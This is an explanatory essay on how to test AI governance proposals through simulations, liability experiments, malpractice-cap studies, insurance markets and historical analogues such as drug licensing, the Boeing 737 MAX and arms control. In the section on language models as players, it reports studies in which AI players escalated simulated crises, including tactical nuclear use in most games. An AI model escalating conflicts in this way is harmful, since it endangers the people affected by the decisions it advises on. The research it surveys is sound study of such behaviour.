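When a model has too many different actors to solve on paper, researchers can simulate them. In an agent-based simulation, they write a rule for how each company, customer or official behaves, let these agents interact on a computer, and observe the overall result.

Suppose a law makes "high-risk" AI systems cost $200,000 more to sell. A company can avoid this cost by redesigning its system to fall just outside the category, without making it safer. If redesign costs are spread evenly across companies between nothing and $1 million, a fifth of companies will redesign immediately. If consultants then learn the method and halve everyone's redesign costs, that share will rise to two-fifths. Official figures might show full compliance throughout.

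Hugo Paz, an engineer in Argentina, argues that the EU AI Act invites this kind of response from companies. The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories, each with its own duties. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that this approach assumes stable causes and predictable companies, and that before a rule takes effect, regulators should simulate how companies will adapt to it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

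The complaint is reasonable, but Paz's main evidence comes from a study of why engineering students drop out of university. Students and AI companies both adapt to rules, but that doesn't show that a simulation of companies would have been accurate enough to improve the Act. Paz accepts that such models are useful for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction.

Defenders of the Act can also say that regulators will learn as they enforce it. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, expect many uncertainties in enforcement and describe how authorities, companies and affected people could learn from experience under the Act's provisions. But companies may redesign their products around the Act's categories before regulators learn this way, and a crude simulation could have revealed that risk for very little money.

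A crude simulation is most useful when it points to a fault that people can confirm in other ways. In April 2026, for instance, MIRI reported that it had amended a definition in its proposed treaty after a colleague's simulation exposed a gap.

### Language models as players

In an ordinary agent-based simulation, a company does only what its programmed rule allows. Researchers can instead ask a language model to play the company, or to play a state or regulator. They describe the player's role, aims and situation, and the model replies with a decision. A program or another language model works out the consequences, and the next round begins.

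Some of the best-known simulations with AI players are about war. In an early study described in a brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, every tested model escalated simulated conflicts to some degree. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reported "sobering" results from newer models playing fictional nuclear powers. One side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026).

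In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border and let the AI players set their own aims. The countries made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

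League and Dawson suspect that the goals in the game cause escalation, whereas Panda and Reddie attribute it to the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats than about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways, since the players had no set goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a list.

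The experiment suggests that instructions could also affect the outcome of a simulated AI treaty. If the briefing tells the player representing China to win the AI race, the treaty may collapse because of that instruction. The designers would need to run the game with several plausible statements of China's aims before blaming the treaty for the collapse.

Changing the instructions given to AI players can have a large effect on a simulation's results. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), language models played the parties affected by American controls on semiconductor exports. Under the default instructions, none of the 77 coalitions that the players proposed included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions called for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of the 72 proposed coalitions did.

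Le and colleagues also tested whether players persuade each other. A player took a given action 5.8 percent of the time without a proposal and 35.5 percent of the time after hearing another player argue for it. But simply listing the action as an option raised the figure to 40.5 percent. If simulated governments sign a treaty after a long negotiation, the arguments may not have influenced their decision.

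### How AI players compare with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same US-China crisis scenario to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three versions of ChatGPT. Players could choose from 21 actions. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious, and describing a player as a pacifist rather than an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference.

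The models did better on whether changing a condition changes the decisions, which matters more for testing a mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of a new weapon, the training of its crew, and how aggressive China was. Only China's behaviour had a significant effect on the experts' decisions. In eight of nine comparisons, the models' results matched the experts' on whether a condition had a significant effect. This is encouraging, though six of the nine comparisons involved conditions that had no detectable effect on the experts.

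Pham and colleagues had seven more recent models play the AI race from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The same penalty might therefore appear unnecessary or useless depending on which company's model plays.

A simulation can match the human average and still misrepresent how people behave. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure, but its games followed different patterns. People also varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the human games into four types. A cautious type made up 39 percent of the human games, 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's games and none of the games played by two of the Gemini models. A rule that works on the average company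 may fail because of one reckless company, and a simulation whose players all behave alike would not reveal that risk.

The AI players also may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger current models would probably do much better, but few researchers check whether they do.

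### The case for AI players

The best reason to use AI players is that researchers can change one thing at a time. League and Dawson point out that AI players can finish hundreds of games in hours, while dozens of games with human players take months. Researchers can also give every AI player the same background and record every move.

For example, the two AI Futures games couldn't show whether the success of a pause depends on which country wants it. With AI players, someone could hold everything else constant and run each version 100 times. If the pause succeeded in 70 games under American leadership and 50 under Chinese leadership, luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. With only ten games each, a result of 7 against 5 could easily be luck.

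League and Dawson also argue that we should compare AI players with human players, who have their own biases, and not with perfection. Students playing nurses or steel executives differ from the people they represent too, but their role-play still predicted decisions better than experts did.

Panda and Reddie reply that wargames exist to study human judgement, so using models in place of people is a "category error". League and Dawson agree that we learn more about models than about people from such games, but they expect people and AI to make more decisions together. If officials ask a language model how to respond to suspected cheating on a treaty, the treaty also has to withstand the model's tendency to escalate.

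Repeating a simulation can't remove a bias that every run shares. Using models from several companies helps, but those models may share biases because they were trained on similar texts.

### Validation

Many researchers judge a simulation only by whether the behaviour in it seems realistic. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies of simulations with language models, 15 of which relied only on such impressions. There are three better checks.

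Calibration means comparing a simulation's results with cases whose outcomes are already known. Suppose researchers simulate ten past treaties, five that lasted and five that collapsed. The simulation ends in collapse for four of the five that really collapsed, but also for three of the five that lasted. A simulated collapse is only about 1.3 times as likely for a treaty that really collapsed as for one that lasted. Someone who gave a new treaty a 50 percent chance of lasting should lower that only to 43 percent if it collapses in the simulation.

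Language models may already know how famous cases ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Researchers can disguise the cases, as Green did for human players, or use events from after the model was trained.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. If hurrying in the worked game could be worth anything from $20 million to $60 million, deterring it could require a detection rate of 20 to 60 percent. We could still reject a regime that catches 10 percent of offenders, but we couldn't say whether catching 50 percent would be enough.

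When the players are language models, the wording of the prompt is also an assumption. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. In one of Pham and colleagues' tests, the letters P and Q stood for the two choices. The story told around the game affected the model's decisions when P meant safe, but not when Q did. The model had also failed a test of whether it understood that version of the game, so its choices are not evidence about strategy.

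The most demanding check is to predict cases that the researchers held back while building the simulation. Le and colleagues did this with 99 AI bills, of which 38 became law. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on the bills that passed and its accuracy on those that failed, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model with the bill's text | 80% |
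| Simple rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress | 86% |
| Language model with the text and earlier events | 89% |
| Several language models combined | 96% |

The simple rule outperformed the language model that had read the bill, which nobody would have noticed without comparing the two. The 96 percent is less impressive than it looks because the models' training ended after 64 percent of the bills had been decided, so those results may have been in their training data. The test also covers only adoption, the first link in a mechanism's causal chain. We have much less evidence for checking predictions of harm.

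Part of that problem is permanent because we never observe what would have happened under the policy a government didn't choose, as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. They would require validation by someone other than the simulation's sponsor, and a public record of who chose the scenarios and what the model can't capture.

Requiring independent validation of a simulation seems fair if a government wants to cite a simulated success as a reason to sign a treaty. The requirement is probably too strict for a drafter who uses the same simulation to look for mistakes, because a lawyer or an engineer can check each suspected mistake without trusting the simulation.

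## Liability rules tested in laboratories and past law reforms

Evidence about liability can come from experiments and law reforms as well as simulations. Economists have paid laboratory participants to make decisions about accidents, and American states have changed how much injured patients can collect from doctors. Both test the claim that people who must pay for harm take more care, which is the main argument for making AI developers liable.

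### The economic argument

Suppose a developer spends *x* on care, and an accident would do harm *h*. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. The expected total cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected cost therefore equals society's, so the level of care that minimizes the developer's cost also minimizes society's.

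Under a negligence rule, the developer pays damages only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the best level of care, meeting that standard is the developer's cheapest option, because it then pays only for the care.

In this invented example, an accident would cause $100 million of harm. The last three columns show the developer's expected cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars, depending on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

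| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Pays for all harm | Pays for half | Pays for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 5 | **3** |
| 2 | 5% | 7 | **4.5** | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2% | **6** | 5 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1% | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

Under strict liability, a developer spends $4 million on care if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes, $2 million if it expects to pay for half, and nothing if it expects to pay for 30 percent. A negligence rule that requires $4 million of care is less sensitive to these expectations. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm would still comply, because complying costs $4 million and its next best choice costs $4.5 million. But the courts would have to know that $4 million is the right amount, which is hard when AI researchers disagree about which precautions work. The economist Steven Shavell argues in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that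 strict liability also makes people consider how much of a risky activity to do, such as how many models to release.

Developers will expect to pay for less than the full harm if victims don't sue or can't prove what caused their injury. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a catastrophe could cost it far less than the harm done. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance weakens the incentive to take precautions if careful and careless developers pay the same premium.

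### Laboratory experiments

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely observe how much care someone took. Guerra and Parisi give this as one reason evidence is scarce, and they count only a few experiments.

Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, had participants repeatedly choose among many levels of care. In theory, strict liability and negligence should have produced the same choices. Under negligence, participants consistently met the standard unless it was far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, they spent too much on care in the early rounds and too little in the final ones. One possible reason is that people can follow a standard under negligence, but under strict liability they have to work out the right level of care from accidents that seldom happen. However, the experiment had no victims, and an accident only cost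 the participant money.

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) reports an experiment with real victims. In each round, a student with 40 tokens had a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another participant's 30 or 50 tokens. The student could pay one token to cut the chance to 1 percent. The table shows how often the 180 students paid.

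| Rule | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 52% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 67% |
| Negligence | 100% | 71% |

Liability increased care, but by much less than the theory predicted. Students with no financial reason to protect a stranger still paid to do so half the time, and under liability they often failed to pay when it was in their interest. The stakes were also tiny, since paying for care under the liability rules raised a student's expected earnings by only 3 to 17 euro cents a round. A company facing a billion-dollar judgment has more reason to calculate whether care is worth the cost.

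In Angelova and colleagues' experiment, students took about as much care when the harm was more than they could pay for as when they could cover it. This doesn't rule out a problem with judgment-proof companies, because the experiment didn't test players with very little to lose. According to the paper's formula, strict liability stops encouraging care when a player has fewer than 25 tokens to lose, and these players had at least 35.

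Who receives the money also affects how much people spend to prevent harm. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, let 154 participants spend up to 240 points to reduce the chance that another person would lose 300. Depending on the rule being tested, participants who caused an accident paid nothing, paid a fine of 270 points that went to charity, or paid the same 270 points to the victim. Someone who cared only about money would have spent nothing on prevention in the first case and 45 points in the other two. Participants spent an average of 49 points with no payment, 99 with the fine and 125 with damages. The efficient amount was 60, about half of what they spent under damages. But participants lost little by overspending, since choosing 120 points instead of 45 raised their expected cost by only about 7 percent.

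Conscience seems to explain part of these results. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet compared strict liability, negligence and no law, under strong or weak enforcement. The later version, *Law and Norms*, reports that a liability rule made people weigh other people's losses more heavily even when the expected payment was too small to deter them.

We don't know whether a company's managers would react as these students did. Managers answer to shareholders, and a competitor may overtake a company that spends twice the efficient amount on safety. The experiments are best treated as a hoop test. If people had ignored payments they had to make with their own money, the case for liability would be seriously weakened. They did respond, but this only modestly supports a rule aimed at corporations.

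### Caps on malpractice damages

Many American states have limited what patients can collect for pain and suffering after a medical error. If liability makes doctors and hospitals more careful, injuries should rise after a state introduces such a cap.

The best-known study to find this is Zabinski and Black (2022), *The deterrent effect of tort law*. It used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 to compare five states that introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. According to Needleman (2022), *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, Zabinski and Black estimated in a 2020 draft that preventable injuries and other adverse events rose by 16 percent after the caps. Malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent.

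The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. In an invented example, injuries rise from 100 to 110 per 10,000 patients in the states with caps and fall from 100 to 95 elsewhere. Without the caps, we would have expected 95 in the first group too, so the estimated effect is 15 extra injuries, or about 16 percent. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the caps. Similar trends before the reforms make that assumption more believable but can't prove it.

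The comparison has other strengths. Zabinski and Black combined 22 measures of patient safety, because each kind of injury is too rare to show a clear change on its own. They also confirmed that payouts fell. If payouts had stayed the same, there would be little reason to expect the caps to affect safety.

When only five states adopt a reform, other changes in those states may explain its apparent effect. In *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, Donohue and Ho found that difference-in-differences estimates of the effect of caps on claims changed sharply with the choice of statistical model. They instead used randomisation inference, which estimates how often an effect as large would appear if other states had adopted the reform. With five adopters among 31 states, there are 169,911 possible groups to compare.

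The size of the effect is also surprising. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early draft for the online law journal Jotwell in 2015, noted that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six good claims gets no payment. Most doctors are insured, and their premiums rarely depend on their own claims record. On these figures, doctors and their insurers pay for less than 2 percent of negligent injuries. Under the simple model, cutting such small payments by a third would barely affect care.

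One explanation is that being sued takes up doctors' time, causes them stress and damages their reputations, and insurance doesn't cover these harms. Caps on damages could reduce them by making lawyers less willing to take cases. Donohue and Ho found no evidence that caps reduced the number of claims, but most studies in a recent review found that they did.

That review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), covers more than 100 pieces of evidence. It concludes that caps generally did not worsen patients' outcomes, and treats Zabinski and Black's result as an exception. Even Zabinski and Black found no clear rise in deaths. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals have an interest in caps, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016)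 found no decline in quality after caps, but did find signs of improvement where states required doctors to meet a higher standard of care.

Courtemanche and Garuccio also describe a more extreme test. Active-duty patients treated on American military bases can't sue their doctors for malpractice. Frakes and Gruber found that doctors did fewer diagnostic procedures for these patients, but found no evidence of worse birth outcomes. Some of the care that liability produces may therefore be defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that protect the doctor without helping the patient.

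A finding of "no significant effect" can be weak evidence. If a study's margin of error runs from a 10 percent fall in injuries to a 20 percent rise, its result fits both no effect and the 16 percent rise reported by Zabinski and Black. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge this problem. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined earlier reviews covering medicine, car accidents and other fields. In every field except the liability of company directors to shareholders, it found no conclusive evidence either way on whether liability deters. The literature is confusing enough that these two reviews disagree about what one 2008 study of births found. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that caps reduced complications, while Courtemanche and Garuccio report that caps increased them.

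Malpractice law probably has some effect on safety, but we can't be confident that the effect is large. This should lower confidence in AI liability only a little. Insurance and unfiled claims weaken doctors' incentive to be careful, and an AI law could be written to avoid some of that. But hospitals know many ways to prevent injuries, while an AI developer who wants to be careful may not know how. The reforms changed the size of awards under an existing rule, so they are better evidence about raising or lowering damages than about creating a new right to sue. They provide almost no evidence about catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

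### What insurers are doing about AI

No study yet seems to measure whether liability makes AI developers more careful. The nearest evidence comes from insurance. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance could develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to specific safety practices. If so, a developer would have a reason to be careful long before anyone sued it.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI (*Acting with AI*, 2026), but many others are withdrawing cover. More insurers are asking state regulators to let them use three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By August 2026, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force, and no policy from a state-licensed insurer replaced the lost cover (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on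 your contractor client's policy*, 2026). In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). In November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies (Lucas, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, 2026).

An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect anyone's AI or reward good practice. Such exclusions are evidence against the prediction that insurers will soon enforce safety, but not strong evidence, because a young market might look like this even if it later matures. They also don't count against liability itself, since a rich company without insurance pays for the whole accident and so has more reason to be careful. And they mainly apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, not the few companies that build frontier models.

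Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, offers a way to predict whether insurance will make a company more or less careful. Having someone else pay for accidents makes a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, but insurers can counteract this with deductibles, inspections and premiums that reflect risk. Trout expects the net benefit to be greatest for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish a company for those as they do for a faulty product. He doesn't expect the market to provide this cover on its own, so he suggests requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the article.

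Liability and insurance can also make safety worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide the findings of investigations because they could prove negligence in court. If AI developers did the same, other developers would not learn from their accidents.

Researchers could test the prediction about premiums fairly cheaply by asking insurers to quote for pairs of AI companies that are identical except that one has much better safety practices. If the quotes hardly differ, insurance is not rewarding care, and a proposal that relies on it to do so fails at that step.

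### Bad rules and low damages

When a liability law disappoints, its supporters can always say that the damages were too low, and sometimes they will be right. In the earlier example, the $2 million precaution was worth taking only if developers expected to pay for at least a fifth of the harm. If they expect to pay for only a tenth, the theory predicts that they will skip it, and doubling the damages might change their minds.

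If people expect to pay for half the harm and can afford to, but still skip the precaution, that is evidence against the claim that liability deters them. The table applies this test to the rule described earlier, under which a developer pays unless it can prove that it took reasonable care.

| Finding | What it counts against | Would higher damages help? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers skip precautions that cost more than they expect to pay | The size of the damages | Yes |
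| Few victims sue, or few can prove the cause | The rules on bringing and proving claims | Partly, by attracting more lawyers and making up for missing claims |
| The harm is larger than developers' assets | The use of this rule for catastrophes | No, but compulsory insurance might |
| Developers spend more on lawyers and hide test results, and injuries don't fall | The design of the rule | No, and they might make it worse |
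| Developers expect to pay much more than the precautions cost, and still don't take them | The deterrence claim itself | Probably not |

An experiment could test whether damages are too low or liability itself is ineffective by giving different groups damages equal to 10, 50 and 200 percent of the harm. If only the groups facing higher damages take more care, the lowest damages were too low. If no group takes more care, liability isn't working on these participants. Teams of experienced managers, paid a bonus that depends on their company's profit, would be better participants than students.

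## Historical analogues, with licensing and arms control as examples

Researchers could study malpractice reform by comparing states that changed a rule with states that did not. Nobody can make that comparison yet for an AI licence or a treaty on AI chips, so people usually argue from an older institution. Supporters of a licence point out that governments already license medicines and aircraft, and supporters of a treaty point to nuclear inspections. Both groups are arguing by analogy, expecting two things that are alike in some ways to turn out alike in another.

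### From an analogy to a test

People can find a historical precedent for almost any position. When American officials debated sending troops to Vietnam in 1965, several of them compared it with Korea, where American troops had saved the South. George Ball, the leading dissenter, compared it with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that officials tend to pick analogies for their surface resemblance, then keep using them after someone points out the differences.

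Officials may also stop looking once they have found a convenient case. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on the example of the Welsh port of Milford Haven when it approved an oil refinery in Maine. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

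To make an analogy testable, we have to say which shared features produce the result. Suppose someone argues that a licensing authority shouldn't rely on AI developers' own tests, because this has gone badly in other industries. The relevant features might be that the firm knows more about its product than the authority does and profits from quick approval. If so, authorities that rely on firms' tests should approve more dangerous products than authorities that run their own. A researcher could list every licensing regime with those two features in ten countries since 1960, before looking up how each one performed. If the regimes that rely on firms' tests did no worse than the others, the argument fails.

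A list of historical analogues has to include failures. If eight of ten successful regimes had independent evaluators, but eight of ten failed regimes had them too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the comparison is not evidence for independent evaluators. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team expected to finish a proposal for a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a colleague how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

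In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials how to use history, recommend writing down how a past case resembles and differs from the present one before relying on it. They also suggest asking which new facts would change the decision, which is in effect a request for a failure condition. They take this question from a doctor who advised the US government on swine flu in 1976. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated about 40 million people, but the pandemic never came.

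### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong tested whether a fixed procedure helps experts use analogies. An administrator briefly describes the situation, lists the possible outcomes and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, notes the similarities and differences, and rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10. For each case, the expert also picks the listed outcome that best matches what happened. The administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance to produce a forecast. In this study, the rule was to forecast the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar.

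They used the same eight conflicts as Green's role-play studies.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who recalled only one case | 38% |
| Experts who recalled two or more | 56% |
| Experts who recalled two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The experts knew useful cases but did not always draw the obvious conclusion from them. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the administrator's rule would have been right 45 percent. Discussing the cases with colleagues did not help, and neither did long experience in managing conflicts.

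Some of the improvement may be luck or selection. Green and Armstrong later tried four other rules for combining the same analogies, and all of them scored about 40 percent. They also did not assign experts to the methods at random. Fewer people answered the longer questionnaire, and those who did may have been more diligent. With four possible outcomes, an accuracy of 46 percent gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, roughly half the ratio for role-play. A forecast from structured analogies should therefore change our confidence in a mechanism only somewhat.

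Nobody has licensed frontier AI under a national law. But a government could ask former drug reviewers and aircraft inspectors to describe cases they worked on, including those that went badly.

### Proof that a drug works

Drug regulation is a useful analogue because the United States made its licensing rules much stricter in a single year. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell the drug unless the agency objected within sixty days. The sedative thalidomide later caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market, but doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised testing, and ten American babies were born with deformities as a result.

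In 1962 Congress began requiring "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. Manufacturers also needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, one company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law did consumers more harm than good. He reasoned that if false claims had led doctors to prescribe useless new drugs, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, both for drugs from before 1962 and for drugs from after it. He concluded that few new drugs had been useless before the law, so it had little waste to prevent. Meanwhile, the number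 of new drugs had dropped from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s.

As Seidman summarises the estimates, consumers gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was therefore $250 to $350 million a year.

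The claim that quality did not improve is the weaker half of the argument. Seidman points out that doctors learn little about a drug from experience unless they run large controlled experiments, and that they get much of their information from the manufacturer. If so, demand for a useless drug could hold steady for years, so steady demand is poor evidence that a drug works. Expert panels also reviewed the drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the agency had classed more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products as not effective. This result is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that there was little waste.

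The claim that the law slowed innovation has held up better, though other causes probably contributed. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy at the time. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law halved it, and something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, caused the rest of the decline. But the count treats every new drug as equally valuable, and we would expect a law against useless drugs to reduce it.

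Peltzman also tried to weigh the law's effect on safety by comparing the harm from occasional disasters like thalidomide with the harm from getting important medicines late. Seidman calls this part highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. Anyone evaluating an AI licence would face the same problem.

More recent evidence also suggests that delay is harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that consumers gained when the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, and that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought enormous net benefits. Both changes still relied on proof of efficacy, since generics copy drugs already shown to work and the vaccines went through large trials, so the findings count against slow approval but not against requiring proof.

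### The Boeing 737 MAX

A licence can also fail because the regulator relies on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve each new airliner design, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans to them by late 2016.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail's stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft's safety and the training its pilots needed did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and 346 people died in the crashes. A committee of the US House of Representatives later blamed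 Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for inadequate oversight.

The Boeing case is strong evidence against a common argument for letting companies test themselves, that no company would hide a serious danger when an accident could ruin it. Boeing had a great deal to lose, and the crashes cost it more than $20 billion.

The 737 MAX is weaker evidence against delegation in general. The FAA has used delegation for decades, while flying in the United States has become much safer. People cite the 737 MAX because it crashed, and they rarely write about the designs that company employees checked properly. A fair test would take every airliner that the FAA certified over, say, thirty years and compare the faults found in parts checked by the manufacturer with those found in parts checked by the agency. The agency probably kept the riskiest parts for itself, so the test would have to compare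 parts of similar risk.

The most useful lesson for an AI licence concerns changes made after evaluation. A developer might pass and then give its model new tools or more autonomy before release. Before the licence takes effect, a government could test for this weakness by having a developer make ten such changes without telling the evaluators, then counting how many they notice.

### What carries over to AI models

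| Feature | Drugs | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker knows more than the regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maker profits from quick approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product stays the same after approval | Mostly | Mostly | No, developers keep updating it |
| Regulator knows the main uses in advance | Mostly | Yes | Only in part |
| People most at risk | Patients | Passengers and crew | Possibly people who never used it |

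The 737 MAX case depended mainly on the first two features, so its lesson about companies that check their own products applies fairly well to AI. The case may even understate the risk, since an AI developer can change its product much more easily than Boeing can.

Drug regulation is a more mixed guide. Expensive tests would presumably discourage some AI developers, as they discouraged some drug companies. The cost of delay could be higher for AI, because a year's wait takes 5 percent of the life of a drug that sells for twenty years but two-thirds of the life of a model that is out of date after eighteen months. (People could still use older models in the meantime.)

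Peltzman's way of measuring benefits does not work for AI licensing. He inferred a drug's quality from demand, but customers might keep paying for a model that is useful to them and dangerous to everyone else. A licence against catastrophic misuse could therefore be very valuable without changing demand. Critics of such a licence can fairly cite his figures on innovation, but not his finding that quality stayed the same.

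### What signed treaties leave out

*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817 that researchers can use. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of the database's 128 agreements have no oversight.

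Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 verified compliance mechanisms, such as a right to inspect a site, in 31 agreements that provide for verification. The parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, but under only 53 percent of those in treaties with more parties. An organisation created by the treaty inspects under another 26 percent, and an existing outside body under the remaining 21 percent. Such organisations also carry out nine of the thirteen "challenge" inspections, which respond to a suspected violation.

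Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, conclude from the same data that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. The conclusion is plausible, but the data show what governments agreed to, not what worked. An inspectorate that missed every violation would still appear in the database. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent choices, because they come from only 31 agreements and negotiators often reuse terms from earlier treaties.

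A bigger problem is that the database contains only agreements that states concluded. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most arms races never produce an agreement because inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side learns how to attack. Suppose one government will sign only if inspectors have at least a 70 percent chance of finding a secret weapons programme. Its rival will accept only inspections that expose few of its other secrets, and those inspections would have only a 50 percent chance of finding the programme. No treaty satisfies both governments, so they go on arming.

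Suppose 100 pairs of rivals consider a treaty with inspections, and 80 are in this position. The other 20 sign. A researcher who studies only those 20 treaties will find that states accepted inspections every time, although four-fifths of the pairs had refused them. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in three cases that are not recorded as successes: Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, much of the arms competition between the world wars, and most of the Cold War arms race. Together these account for nearly 40 percent of all arms spending in the past two centuries.

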